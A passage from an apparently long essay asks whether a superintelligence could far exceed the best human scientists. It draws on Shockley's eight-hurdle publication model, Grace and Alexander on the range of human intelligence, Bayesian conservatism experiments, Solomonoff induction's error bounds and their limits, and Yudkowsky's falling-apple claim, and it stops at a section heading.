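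The ratio between the best and weakest performers' scores depends on how hard the test is. In one year of the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and somebody scored 100, according to AI Impacts. There is no finite ratio between those scores. An easier exam would have given the weaker entrants some marks, so the ratio between the same people would have been finite and perhaps modest.

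Wechsler knew that he had to reconcile his small ratios with the existence of Einstein. According to Stephenson, he held that a genius and a merely superior person differ very little in capacity, but that this slight difference leads to vast differences in what they produce. Stephenson concluded, more optimistically, that the simple ideas of a Newton or an Einstein are within the range of a great many people who would never believe it. He gave no evidence for this, and he seems to overlook that thinking of an idea first is much harder than following it afterwards.

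### Eight steps to a paper

Shockley supplied a mechanism that could turn slight differences into vast ones. An ecologist describes it in *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, a post on the blog Dynamic Ecology. To publish a paper, a scientist must think of a good problem, work on it, recognise a worthwhile result, decide when to stop and write up, write adequately, profit from criticism, find the determination to submit the paper, and persist in making the changes a journal asks for. If *p*₁ is the chance of getting past the first of these hurdles, *p*₂ the chance of getting past the second, and so on, then

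rate of publication ∝ *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × … × *p*₈

A researcher who is 50 per cent better than a colleague at each of the eight steps will therefore publish 1.5⁸, or about 26 times, as much. Publishing fifty times as much takes an advantage of only 63 per cent at each step.

People who are better at everything are rare, however. A commenter on the ecologist's post calculates that if the eight abilities were unrelated, only about four researchers in a thousand would be above average at all of them. We can combine the model with the card-sorting ratio to see how much this matters. Suppose that each ability is log-normal and differs by a factor of 2.5 between Wechsler's two extremes. If *r* is the correlation between the logarithms of any two abilities, the ratio between the same two extremes of output is

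2.5 to the power √(8 + 56*r*)

If the abilities are unrelated, *r* is 0 and the ratio is about 13, because a researcher's strengths and weaknesses partly cancel out. If they are perfectly correlated, *r* is 1 and the ratio is about 1,500. A correlation of 0.18 gives a ratio of about fifty, which is Shockley's figure. Output can therefore vary fiftyfold without any single ability varying by more than a factor of 2.5. The calculation can't show that the gap arises this way, because nobody has measured the eight abilities on scales like these.

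So Yudkowsky could be right that Einstein was close to other people in ability, and Hofstadter could also be right that he was far ahead of them in results. By the same multiplication, a machine 10 per cent better than Einstein at every step would produce about twice as much as he did. One 50 per cent better would produce 26 times as much, and one twice as good would produce 256 times as much.

This has a limit, because no chance can be greater than 1. If Einstein got past each hurdle nine times out of ten, he completed 43 per cent of the projects he started, and a flawless machine that started the same number would finish only 2.3 times as many. If he got past each hurdle half the time, the machine would finish 256 times as many. We therefore can't use the model to show that a machine could far exceed the best scientists without an estimate of how often those scientists fail at each hurdle.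 A machine could also start more projects, but that would be an advantage in speed.

One bad step can also cancel the advantage of all the others. If a machine were twice as good as a leading chemist at seven steps but had a hundredth of the chemist's chance of carrying out the work, because it couldn't handle glassware, its output would be 2⁷ ÷ 100, or 1.28 times the chemist's. Several commenters on the ecologist's post note that researchers get round their weaknesses by collaborating, and the machine could do the same by having a technician do the lab work. Its output might then depend mainly on how many technicians it had.

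Most of the eight steps have little to do with inference. The ecologist observes that the last two are about coping with rejection. Thinking of a good problem is close to hypothesis generation, and recognising a worthwhile result is close to weighing evidence. A researcher who was 50 per cent better at those two and ordinary at the other six would publish 2.25 times as much as a colleague who was ordinary at all eight. So a large gap in papers is compatible with a modest gap in reasoning, and persistence may account for much of the remaining difference in output.

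Shockley's other explanation was that the power to connect ideas might multiply as a person keeps more of them in mind. To take an invented example, a person who can keep five ideas in mind at once has 31 possible combinations to consider, counting single ideas, and a person who can keep ten has 1,023. If discoveries come from trying combinations, doubling the capacity gives 33 times as many chances. A machine could presumably keep far more than ten ideas available, but the number of useless combinations would grow just as fast, so it would also need a good way of choosing which combinations to try.

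### What else lengthens a publication list

By the ecologist's account, Shockley concluded that employers should hire the very best researchers and pay them more, because the best researcher in a laboratory is likely to earn only 50 to 100 per cent more than the average one while producing about ten times as much. Whether the extra pay is worth it depends on how much of the output comes from the researcher's own ability.

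Some of the gap in output between scientists comes from training. A thousand years ago, the median person couldn't read or do written arithmetic, and schools have changed that without changing the brain much. Scientists also differ in how well they were taught and how long they have practised. AI Impacts accepts that learning and non-cognitive skills may explain part of the gap.

Chance explains some of the short publication lists, but it can't produce the long ones. If everyone in a laboratory were equally good and published one paper every four years on average, at random times, about 37 per cent of them would publish nothing in any given four-year period, which fits Zener's "more than a third". But only about four people in a thousand would publish five papers or more, and almost nobody would publish ten.

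Luck influences when a scientist does the work that makes them famous. *Quantifying the Evolution of Individual Scientific Impact* (Sinatra et al., 2016) found that a scientist's most cited paper is equally likely to be any of the papers they publish, from first to last. It also found that some scientists' papers attract more citations than others' throughout their careers, so luck doesn't explain all the differences between scientists.

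Early luck can also have lasting effects. Scientists who win recognition get money, students and invitations, which help them win more. Sociologists call this cumulative advantage or the Matthew effect. Suppose two equally able scientists have one success each, and each later success goes to one of them with a probability proportional to the successes he already has. In the long run, every division of the successes between them is equally likely, so there is a one in five chance that one ends up with at least nine times as many as the other. Several commenters on the ecologist's post think this explains the pattern better than hurdles do. The ecologist replies that he hopes they are wrong because he finds the hurdles more hopeful, but that isn't evidence for hurdles. Publication counts alone can't show which explanation is right, because both mechanisms would produce a few scientists with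 very many publications and many with few.

Measures of a scientist's output also depend on who gets the credit. Over the past century, the number of papers per scientist has fallen slightly, but the average scientist's name still appears on about as many papers, because more people now sign each one. The head of a large group can sign far more papers than one person could write. When credit goes only to whoever finishes first, the faster of two scientists can get nearly all of it, as Adler did.

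The number of papers a scientist publishes also depends on the kind of work they do. A chemist whose experiments take a week will publish more than an equally good one whose experiments take two years. Some of the people in Shockley's laboratories who published nothing may have been working on secret projects or keeping the equipment running.

Most of these factors make differences in ability look larger than they are. Counting papers can also make them look smaller, because it gives Einstein's first paper on relativity the same weight as a routine measurement of a melting point. A diligent mediocre scientist can therefore easily outrank a great one. So although paper counts are good evidence that scientists' output varies enormously, they are a rather poor measure of how much better the best scientists reason.

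### Broken rocket cars

In *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015), Katja Grace of AI Impacts argues that even if the best scientists reason much better than average ones with almost the same brains, it doesn't follow that a small change in design makes a large difference. Nor, she argues, does it follow that engineers who can build a machine as clever as the village idiot will soon be able to build one as clever as Einstein.

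She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, although some reach a few hundred miles an hour and others barely move. An enthusiast is building a car that is not quite as fast as the slowest one in the yard. Since the cars are so similar, he expects his to become very fast soon after it reaches two miles an hour. But a slow rocket car may just have a broken fuel tank, which a mechanic might fix in an afternoon because nearly all the work of designing a fast car has already been done. The enthusiast hasn't done any of that work, and making his car equally fast could take two centuries.

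Grace argues that people may differ in the same way. Each generation is born with some new genetic mutations, and most of those that affect the brain do harm. Natural selection slowly removes the harmful ones, so their number in the population settles where removals balance new arrivals. People differ in intelligence because some carry more of these mutations than others. The size of the differences depends on how often mutations arise, how much harm each one does and how strongly selection favours intelligence. It doesn't depend on how hard it would be to design a better brain, so we would see a wide range of ability whether that was hard or easy.

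If wide variation is about as probable when brains are hard to improve as when they are easy to improve, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and observing the variation gives us almost no evidence about which is true. Grace allows for one exception. The variation would be informative if the harm from a typical mutation were closely related to the difficulty of designing a slightly better brain. She considers it plausible, but not proven, that mutations cause most of the differences between people, and she thinks this possibility is enough to weaken any conclusion we draw from those differences.

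A commenter on Grace's post suggested that computers might soon become better copies of the same design. Grace replied that this would be strange, because people working hard on AI would be unlikely to have a good design and build only broken copies of it. But unlike a rocket car, an AI system often improves a great deal when developers make it larger and train it on more data, with little change to the design. The commenter also pointed out that a single design may allow a wider range of intelligence than the one found in people, and Grace's argument about mutations gives no reason to doubt that.

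Grace's argument is therefore strong against one use of the narrow-range claim, the prediction that a machine will go from dull to brilliant almost at once because dull and brilliant human brains are so alike. It has no bearing on how far above Einstein a machine could go. She told another commenter that she thinks AI far beyond human abilities is likely.

### Mice, chimpanzees and Einstein on one scale

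Scott Alexander found Yudkowsky's picture convincing until he saw Grace's evidence of how slowly machines had crossed the human range. On Slate Star Codex, he tried several ways to reconcile the two, including one that relied on mutations. He usually likes such explanations but thought this one left too much out. Mutations can explain why people differ, but not why the gap between an average person and Einstein should be anywhere near as large as the gap between a mouse and an average person.

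One of Alexander's alternatives is that people do some tasks with the wrong equipment. He imagines a girl with a $5,000 gaming computer that her parents have locked to run only Minecraft, a block-building game. She needs a calculator for her homework, so she builds one out of blocks in the game, and it manages a couple of operations a second however fast the computer is. Most people may play chess in a similarly roundabout way, while masters have found a more direct way to use their brains. That would let nearly identical brains produce very different results. Alexander raised driving as an objection. Driving relies on abilities to see and move that evolution did build, yet in 2017 self-driving cars seemed to have stalled between the worst human drivers and the best.

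A machine may also seem to stay in the human range because it is far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others. Alexander accepts that this happens but is surprised that the average falls within the human range so often. One of his readers suggests that people only hold contests between humans and computers where both have a chance of winning, which excludes tasks like compiling spreadsheets.

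The explanation he develops most is that the human range is immense. He imagines a "Zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. The village idiot is still far cleverer than a chimpanzee, as everyone expects, but nearly four fifths of the distance from the mouse to Einstein lies between the village idiot and Einstein. If a project took five years to reach a chimpanzee's level and continued at the same steady rate, it would need about another 45 years to reach Einstein's.

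Alexander chose the numbers on his scale to fit his explanation, so they show that it is consistent but are no evidence that it is true. If he had put the village idiot at 150 instead of 50, the same reasoning would support Yudkowsky's view. For a real measure, Alexander uses the encephalisation quotient, which compares the size of an animal's brain with the size expected for its body. Mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and people 7.5. The gap between chimpanzees and people is larger than the gap between mice and chimpanzees if we subtract the scores, and smaller if we divide them. Either way, a single score for the whole human species doesn't measure how far apart two humans are.

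He then compares brain sizes. In a sample of 46 European-American men, brains ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, and he gives a range of 275 to 500 for chimpanzees. He says the gap between the largest and smallest human brains is "about the same" as the gap between the smallest human brain and a chimpanzee's. But by his figures, the first gap is 450 cubic centimetres and the second is 550 to 775, or about 20 to 70 per cent larger. In relative terms, the largest human brain is 1.4 times the size of the smallest, and the smallest is at least twice the size of a chimpanzee's.

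The 46 men also didn't include a genius or a village idiot, as far as anyone knows, and brain size is a poor way to tell them apart. Einstein's brain weighed about 1,230 grams at his death, a little below the average for men. Its volume was just under 1,200 cubic centimetres, which would put him in the lower half of the sample. Alexander calls brain size a very weak measure and argues that it probably understates the differences between people, because most harmful mutations make a brain less efficient without making it smaller. This is reasonable, but if the important differences don't show up in brain size, we can't use the comparison with chimpanzees to measure them.

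Learning speed would be a better test, because animals and people can attempt the same task. In an experiment from the 1960s, subjects learned to pick the odd one out of a set of objects. Monkeys needed 1,470 trials, chimpanzees 1,310, children aged four to six 760, and the best human learners 138. The children were about twice as fast as the monkeys, and the best learners were more than five times as fast as the children. These measurements fit the pattern Alexander's scale predicts, but they come from a single old experiment on one simple task, and young children don't fairly represent ordinary human ability.

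Alexander defends the idea of an immense human range with a comparison to whales. Two subspecies of blue whale differ more in size than a bacterium and an elephant do, so perhaps human brainpower is as exceptional among animals as the size of whales. The comparison works only if we subtract one weight from the other instead of dividing. An elephant weighs more than a billion billion times as much as a bacterium, while the two whales differ by much less than a factor of ten. The same choice, between an ordinary and a logarithmic scale, divided the readers of Yudkowsky's essay.

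He also mentions a calculation by the physicist Stephen Hsu that genetic engineering could ultimately produce people a hundred standard deviations above average, with an IQ of about 1,000. At 15 points per standard deviation, the IQ would be 1,600, but neither score means much because nobody has come close to either. The calculation also assumes that small genetic effects, which researchers measure among ordinary people, would keep adding up without limit. It rests on a sound but more modest idea, that if harmful mutations hold everyone back, even Einstein fell somewhat short of what a human brain can do.

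Alexander gives up the narrow-range claim, but his explanation doesn't make the large-room claim any less likely. He argues that if evolution raised our ancestors so far above the other apes in a few million years, intelligence must be easy to increase once the basic design exists. He compares it to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but is easy to enlarge by adding more hydrogen. He admitted that AI progress didn't look like this in 2017, when improving a chess program or self-driving car still took a great deal of work. The comparison is also too optimistic for science, because a larger mind may still have to wait for experiments.

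## The ideal Bayesian reasoner, and how far people fall short of it

To measure how close people come to ideal Bayesian reasoning, we need a task simple enough that we can calculate the best possible answer and compare it with theirs. Psychologists in the 1960s used one that required only two bags of poker chips.

### Twelve chips from a bag

The psychologist Ward Edwards describes the task in *Conservatism in human information processing* (1968). One bag holds 70 per cent red chips and 30 per cent blue, and another holds the reverse. The experimenter tosses a coin to choose a bag. The subject draws a chip, notes its colour and puts it back, repeating this until there have been 12 draws, of which eight are red and four are blue. The subject then estimates the probability that the chosen bag is the mostly red one.

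A red chip is 7/3 times as probable if the bag is the mostly red one, and a blue chip is 7/3 times as probable if it is the other. The four blues therefore cancel four of the reds, and the other four reds multiply the odds by 7/3 each. Since the odds started even, they are now

(7/3)⁴ ≈ 30 to 1

which is a probability of 97 per cent. Subjects typically said something between 70 and 80 per cent.

| Answer | Odds on the mostly red bag | Bits of evidence used | Share of the available evidence |
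|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 to 1 | 1.2 | 25% |
| 75% | 3 to 1 | 1.6 | 32% |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 2.0 | 41% |
| 97% (correct) | 30 to 1 | 4.9 | 100% |

Subjects used about a third of the evidence. An answer of 70 per cent would have been right after a single red chip. Edwards's rough general rule is that people need two to five observations to change their opinions as much as one should. In the mostly red bag, reds outnumber blues by about four in every ten draws, so an ideal reasoner usually needs about ten draws to reach 97 per cent, while someone who uses a third of the evidence needs about thirty.

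Edwards thought people fell short mainly because they understood what each chip meant by itself but couldn't combine the evidence from 12 of them. *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (Phillips and Edwards, 1966) reports three experiments on the same kind of problem, in which the shortfall didn't depend on the prior, stayed constant as the data increased, and was smaller when each observation carried less evidence. If the shortfall stays constant, people lag behind the ideal by a fixed factor however much data they see.

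The subjects may also have discounted the later chips out of a habit that is sensible outside the laboratory, where observations are seldom independent. Twelve newspapers that all copy one news agency, for example, provide little more evidence than one. If the subjects were following this habit, the experiment makes people look worse at inference than they are in ordinary life.

Anyone who knows Bayes' rule can work out the exact answer with a pencil, so the best human performance at this task cannot be improved on. A superintelligence that saw the same 12 chips would also have to say 97 per cent, and it would be overconfident if it said 99.9.

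### Films, life spans and neglected priors

Edwards's subjects got their prior from the coin toss, but in life people have to supply their own, and many psychologists have thought that they do this badly. Suppose that a disease affects one person in 1,000, and that a test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5 per cent of healthy people. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is 20, so the odds that a patient who tests positive has the disease are 20 to 999, or about 2 per cent. Someone who ignores the prior will say 95 per cent. That answer is much worse than any in the table, but the error stays the same size, about 10 bits, however many tests follow. Two or three more independent tests would make up for it.

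Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) tested whether people have good priors about familiar things by asking them, for example, how long a man of 60 will live, or how much a film that has made $40 million so far will make in total. The ideal answer depends on how the quantity is distributed. Suppose that half as many films reach $80 million as reach $40 million, that the same holds for every doubling, and that we look at a film at a random point in its earnings. The median of the probable totals is then √2 times what the film has made so far, or about $57 million. If the film has made twice as much, the prediction doubles. Life spans, however, cluster around an average, so we shouldn't expect a man of 60 to live twice as long as a man of 30.

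People's answers followed the right pattern in each case, with a bell curve for life spans and a power law for films. People even did well on the reigns of Egyptian pharaohs. Griffiths and Tenenbaum concluded that everyday judgements follow the same optimal principles as perception and memory.

However, the answers that matched the ideal were averages over many people. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, suggested that the accuracy came mainly from the averaging, and that simple rules of thumb could explain the individual answers. If one person remembers a few hits and another remembers a few flops, both may predict a film's earnings badly even though the average of their predictions is excellent. Marcus and Davis (2013), in *How Robust Are Probabilistic Models of Higher-Level Cognition?*, objected more broadly that researchers who find people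 near-optimal often rely on choices made after the fact. This is a serious problem, because a researcher who chooses the prior after seeing the answers can make many answers look optimal. Both criticisms weaken the claim that each person knows accurately how film earnings are distributed, but neither suggests that individuals are hundreds of times worse than the ideal at using evidence.

When people are given the hypotheses, and there are few enough to weigh one by one, they seem to come within a small factor of the ideal. If an ideal reasoner could learn vastly more than people from the same data, most of its advantage must come from elsewhere. It could come from generating hypotheses, as when Einstein arrived at the equations of general relativity, or from problems too big for anyone to compute. A doctor can list 40 diseases, but a patient may have any combination of them, which makes about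 a trillion hypotheses. Learning more from each observation also depends partly on hypotheses. The faint smell of a failed experiment is no evidence about the catalyst until a chemist thinks of a reason why one compound would smell and another wouldn't.

The digits of π show how large the advantage could be. In binary, they look like coin tosses, and a person who isn't told their source will probably never predict the next one better than chance. If someone suggests π, the same person can check with a computer in a minute and be almost certain after 30 digits match.

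### Every program as a hypothesis

In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff published Solomonoff induction, a method for predicting a sequence of 0s and 1s. It starts with a list of every pattern a computer can produce, including the digits of π. The user must first write the observations as 0s and 1s. The method then has four steps, which Marcus Hutter, one of its leading advocates, sets out in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007).

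We choose a programming language that can express any computation, and treat every program in it that prints 0s and 1s as a hypothesis about the sequence. A program may print zeros forever, the digits of π, or the positions of the planets predicted by some law of gravity.

Each program gets a prior of 2 to the minus its length in bits, so a 3-bit program has a weight of 1/8 and a 10-bit program a weight of 1/1,024. These weights favor simplicity, but Hutter shows that they also follow from treating all programs of one large fixed length as equally likely. If a program needs only its first 3 bits, the remaining bits can be anything, so an eighth of all the long programs behave exactly like it.

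Each program either printed the sequence observed so far or didn't, so its likelihood is 1 or 0. The reasoner drops the programs that made a mistake, and the others keep their weights relative to each other.

To predict the next digit, we add up the weights of the surviving programs that print a 1 next and divide by the total weight of the survivors that print either a 0 or a 1 next. In symbols, if *M*(*x*) is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with *x*, the probability of a 1 after *x* is *M*(*x*1) divided by *M*(*x*0) + *M*(*x*1).

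Suppose the language has only three programs. A 3-bit program prints zeros forever, a 4-bit program prints 0 and 1 alternately, and a 10-bit program prints ten zeros, then ones forever. Two zeros in a row rule out the alternating program. After ten zeros, the other two programs both fit perfectly, but their weights are 1/8 and 1/1,024, a ratio of 128 to 1, so the probability that the next digit is a 1 is 1/129. If it is a 1, only the 10-bit program remains, and the method predicts ones with certainty from then on.

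The full method uses infinitely many programs. It can also handle random data, such as the tosses of a biased coin, because some programs compute probabilities instead of definite digits. Hutter notes that explicitly including these programs changes the weights of sequences by at most a constant factor.

### At most 347

Solomonoff induction comes with a remarkable guarantee. Let *K* be the length in bits of the shortest program for the process that really produces the data. Let *q* be the true probability that the next digit is a 1, and *p* the probability that Solomonoff induction gives it. Then the expected total of the squared errors, (*p* − *q*)², added up over the whole sequence, is at most

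(ln 2 / 2) × *K*, or about 0.35*K*

For a process with a 1,000-bit program, which is about as long as 125 characters of ordinary text, the total squared error is at most about 347, however long the data run. That allows at most about 1,400 errors of 0.5, or 35,000 errors of 0.1.

We can derive the bound by counting bits of evidence. The true process is one of the hypotheses, and its weight is at least 2 to the minus *K*. The method therefore gives any data at least that fraction of the probability that the true process gives them, so the evidence for the true process over the method's own predictions can never exceed *K* bits. When *p* differs from *q*, the next digit adds an average of at least 2(*p* − *q*)²/ln 2 bits to this evidence. Dividing *K* bits by 2/ln 2 gives the bound. Hutter states the result for a different measure of error, and a standard inequality converts it to squared errors.

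If the sequence involves no chance, the argument is even simpler. Suppose we always guess the digit with more weight behind it. Each time we guess wrong, we eliminate programs that held at least half the remaining weight. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below the true program's weight, 2 to the minus *K*, so it can halve at most *K* times. If the true program is 1,000 bits long, we therefore make at most 1,000 wrong guesses.

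If the laws behind the data are short, an ideal reasoner needs few surprising observations to learn them. This is the mathematical basis for the idea that a superior mind could learn a great deal from little data, and for the well-known claim that a superintelligence could work out gravity from three frames of webcam video.

The same mathematics also supports the view that data limit even an ideal reasoner. Hutter notes that for most processes no method can avoid making a number of errors roughly proportional to *K*, because there are about 2 to the power *K* programs of that length and it takes *K* bits to tell them apart. The laws of physics may be short, but the details of a living cell, shaped by billions of years of accidents, may not be. If a full description of the cell takes a billion bits, even an ideal reasoner has to get roughly that much information from somewhere. *Limits to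 Learning*, an essay on an online forum about AI, argues that data set a fundamental limit to intelligence, whatever kind of brain or machine it runs on. That is true for complicated subjects, but an ideal reasoner could learn a subject with short laws from far less data than people have needed.

We also can't tell from the bound when the errors will come. A program that prints zeros for the first million days and then ones is only about 20 bits longer than one that prints zeros forever, so Solomonoff induction never quite rules out a change. It gives a higher probability to a change on day 1,048,576 than on most days near it, because that number is 2 to the 20th power and so has a short description. Hutter admits that this looks odd, but points out that people expected computers to fail on 1 January 2000 for a similar reason.

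The bound can also be far too pessimistic when the data are rich in information. Hutter imagines a sequence in which every observation is the same picture, which takes a million bits to describe. The bound allows about a million errors. But after the first picture, the process has a very short description, "the same again", and a sharper bound allows only a few further errors. The sharper bound depends on how much of the process remains to be described, given everything the reasoner has already seen.

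### A guarantee without a computer

The bound limits errors but doesn't account for the computation needed to make the predictions. If we know only that the right program is 1,000 bits long and have to test candidates blindly, we have 2^1000 programs to search, a number with 302 digits. A computer that had tested a billion billion programs a second since the Big Bang would by now have tested every program of about 118 bits.

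The weights can't be calculated exactly, however long we spend. We would need to know which programs print a few digits and then run forever without printing another, and no general procedure can identify all of them in advance. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Sven Neth, 2022) explains that we can approximate the weights by stopping the search after a fixed time and using the programs found so far. With more time, the approximate predictions eventually settle on the right values, but they can get worse along the way, and we can't tell how close they are.

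An everyday cipher shows how far any real computer can fall short of the ideal reasoner. The cipher turns a secret 256-bit key into an endless stream of binary digits that look random. If the cipher and key together make a program of 5,000 bits, an ideal reasoner predicting each digit in turn would make at most 5,000 mistakes and then predict the rest perfectly. Nobody knows a way for an actual computer to do noticeably better than coin tossing without the key, even given the cipher's design. A few hundred digits contain enough evidence to identify the key, but there are about 10⁷⁷ keys to try.

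If nature were like a cipher, a superintelligence would be no better at physics than we are. But people have found many of nature's laws, so it isn't like that throughout. They could find them partly because a theory that is half right often predicts better than no theory, so they had reason to keep that half. Suppose a 1,000-bit program consists of 50 parts of 20 bits each, and each correct part improves the predictions by itself. Finding them all takes at most 50 × 2²⁰ trials (about 52 million), which a laptop could manage. How far a superintelligence could exceed human scientists depends on how many undiscovered laws resemble this program and how many resemble the cipher. The laws we know are a biased sample, because they are the ones people were able to find.

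A short answer can be hard to find even without a cipher. *Limits to Learning* cites the numerals we use now, which any child can learn, although generations of Romans did their sums without them. The essay concludes that people must test many ideas that don't work to find simple ones that do. But most of those tests don't require experiments. A Roman who thought of a symbol for zero could have checked whether it was useful on a wax tablet, and a machine could try out millions of notations without any new data.

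### Which programming language?

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In the example with three programs, the program that prints zeros forever took 3 bits, and the one that prints ten zeros followed by ones took 10. Someone could design a language that swaps those lengths. With that language, Solomonoff induction would give a probability of 128/129 to a 1 after the same ten zeros.

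Neth connects this with the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about an invented colour, "grue". An emerald is grue if it is green and someone has observed it, or if it is blue and nobody has. Every emerald seen so far fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. "Green" seems simpler, but it would be the more complicated idea in a language that had a basic word for grue and none for green. Unless we have a reason to prefer one language, Solomonoff induction gives us no reason to expect the next emerald to be green.

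Its defenders reply that the choice matters less as data accumulate. Any program in one language will run in another with a translator in front of it, so changing the language changes *K* by no more than the length of the translator. The penalty for a bad language is a fixed number of bits, as it was for neglecting the prior in the medical test. Neth also describes a proof that the predictions from any two languages almost certainly converge in the end.

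But the translator may be longer than the data. If it takes 5,000 bits and we have only 1,000 digits, the guarantee is worthless because it allows an error on every digit. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that when the shortest program is longer than the sequence, nothing guarantees that the method will get even one digit right. Solomonoff induction's guarantee is therefore weakest when data are scarce, which is where the ideal reasoner's advantage was supposed to be most impressive.

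Leike and Hutter's most drastic results concern AIXI, an ideal agent that uses Solomonoff's hypotheses to choose actions as well as to make predictions. They construct a language in which a very short program describes a world that forever punishes any departure from a certain routine. An agent whose prior is based on this language sticks to the routine as long as it brings some reward, so it never finds out that the punishment doesn't exist. Pure prediction avoids this trap because the next digit arrives whatever the predictor expects. Science involves both prediction and action. Much of astronomy consists of watching what the sky does anyway, but a chemist must decide which experiment to run, and the bound on errors doesn't stop a bad prior from ruling out the experiment that would correct it.

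Researchers have tried to find a natural choice of language. One could require that the language have short translators to and from some standard language, but Leike and Hutter point out that somebody then has to choose the standard. Markus Müller tried to avoid this choice by ranking languages according to how easily they can imitate each other, but found that the procedure doesn't settle on an answer. The problem is probably milder in practice, because nobody has to use a language designed to make grue simple, and ordinary programming languages are fairly easy to translate into each other. This is a good reason not to worry much about the choice, but it relies on our experience of which languages are useful, which is itself a kind of prior.

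### Starting with a good prior

Because the ideal method is uncomputable, people usually approximate it. Solomonoff called his method a "gold standard", which real systems can approach without reaching. Hutter lists several successful approximations, including ordinary file-compression programs, which exploit repetition in data. These programs are still far from the ideal, and a typical one would fail to compress the binary digits of π.

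Neth argues that this answer conflicts with the one about language. The proof of convergence applies to the exact method, which nobody can run, but not to approximations, because of an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any predictor that works on a real computer, someone can write a program that runs the predictor and always prints the digit to which it gives the lower probability. The predictor will never do better than chance on that program's output, however much data it receives. Every workable predictor therefore fails on some sequence, and two predictors that fail on different sequences may disagree forever. Tom Sterkenburg, another philosopher who has studied the method, also concluded that Putnam's argument stands.

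The argument is sound, but it matters more for philosophy than for physics. We have no reason to expect natural processes to compute our predictor's output and then do the opposite, and two sensible approximations may make the same predictions about everything anyone will ever observe. Neth shows only that we lose the guarantee, but that is still a real loss for anyone who cites Solomonoff induction as proof of what a machine could do, because that proof relies on the guarantee.

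A better reply from those who see a lot of room above the best human scientists is that a real system can start with existing knowledge. Hutter suggests giving the method all of our scientific knowledge first and the new data afterwards. The whole sequence is then much longer than any reasonable translator between languages, so the choice of language should matter much less. The new law may also have a much shorter description for a reasoner who already knows the rest of physics, just as the second picture in Hutter's example needed almost no further description. If existing knowledge supplies all but 40 bits of a 1,000-bit program, even a blind search has only about a trillion candidates, and a large computer could test them all in a day if each test were quick.

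The reply is convincing, but accepting it means giving up part of the original claim. A machine that starts with a library and then learns a law from a few observations gets most of the bits from the library. Human scientists also start with a good prior, from evolution and education. The machine's advantage would then depend on how much more of the library it can use and how many more candidates it can test. The bound on errors doesn't limit or measure either of these.

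## What three frames of a falling apple can reveal

The best-known claim about learning a great deal from very little data comes from Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008). He says that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would think of general relativity by the time it had seen three frames of a falling apple. General relativity is Einstein's theory of gravity, in which matter curves space and time and a falling object follows the curve. We know precisely what the theory predicts for an apple and roughly how well a webcam can locate one, so we can calculate how much anyone could learn about gravity from the three frames.

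### A civilisation of Einsteins

The story is set in a world where the average IQ is 140 on our scale, and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein instead of one in a million. One night the stars begin to change brightness. As seen from Earth, one star changes every second, becoming brighter or dimmer by a factor of exactly 256. People record the changes as a string of binary digits. After about seven weeks and 4,194,304 bits, the changes stop.

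Almost everyone with any talent for science works on the string. Neighbouring groups of 32 bits resemble each other, and the message roughly repeats every 16,384 bits, so the researchers arrange it as a grid of 256 rows with 512 groups in each. The grid looks like a picture, except that the groups differ less from side to side than from top to bottom. After years of work, two theories remain. One treats the grid as a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, with three dimensions of one kind and two of another. The other treats it as a cellular automaton, an array of cells that change according to fixed rules. To guard against theories that merely fit the data in hindsight, the researchers show only the first 32 rows to brilliant students who have never seen the message, and check how well the students' models predict the other 224.

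A second grid arrives ten years after the first. Its first 128 bits fit small movements in the five-dimensional space and look nothing like what the leading automaton theories predict. Physicists then propose laws of motion. They can find how fast each object moves by comparing two grids, but they need a third to find how the speeds change. When the third grid arrives ten years later, they have to make a major revision to their theory. The fourth grid adds little, and the fifth, sixth and seventh look almost exactly as expected.

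Each of these grids holds roughly a twelfth as much data as an uncompressed frame of video, which has about 50 million bits at 1,920 by 1,080 pixels and 24 bits per pixel. But the civilisation has plenty of time to think, because a whole planet spends ten years on each grid. Yudkowsky argues that a fast enough machine could put a comparable amount of thought into each frame from a webcam.

The physicists succeed because Yudkowsky wrote the story that way, so their success isn't evidence that real physicists would. A commenter on *That Alien Message* objects that the story's physicists already live in a world with laws of physics, which they can modify and try out on the grid, while a machine that has seen only a few frames has no such starting point. Yudkowsky partly anticipates this by arguing that mathematicians would have invented calculus, and projections from three dimensions onto two,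 without ever having seen an example of either. He mentions Bernhard Riemann, who worked out the geometry of curved spaces before Einstein had a use for it. Riemann's geometry is a good example of a hypothesis that was ready before the data, but he had spent his whole life looking at a three-dimensional world.

### Two readings of the claim

Yudkowsky's wording is more cautious than most retellings. He writes that by the third frame general relativity would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration", though perhaps ranked below Newtonian mechanics. He adds that the machine might guess the theory from the first frame if it could see how a blade of grass bends.

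This could mean only that general relativity is on the machine's list of possible explanations, or it could mean, more strongly, that the frames make the theory probable. The weaker claim is true of an ideal reasoner using Solomonoff induction before the camera has recorded anything, because that reasoner starts with every computable hypothesis. The weaker claim is more interesting for a machine with limited time, which can examine only some theories and must choose which.

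A computational physicist who writes as titotal argues against the strong reading of Yudkowsky's claim in *Could a Superintelligence Deduce General Relativity from a Falling Apple?* (2023). He takes Yudkowsky to mean that three frames would put Newton's law of gravity near the top of the machine's list of hypotheses, and that one frame of an apple and one of grass would make general relativity fairly likely. He grants that Yudkowsky might mean only that the machine would invent the equations while playing with mathematics. He replies that a monkey at a typewriter could also produce the equations, but nobody would say it had deduced them.

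Both men accept that data limit what any mind can learn. Yudkowsky thinks the limit is far above anything people have achieved, but he grants that a bit gives no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. In the apple example, most of what the webcam records may have almost no correlation with the laws of gravity.

### Measuring the fall

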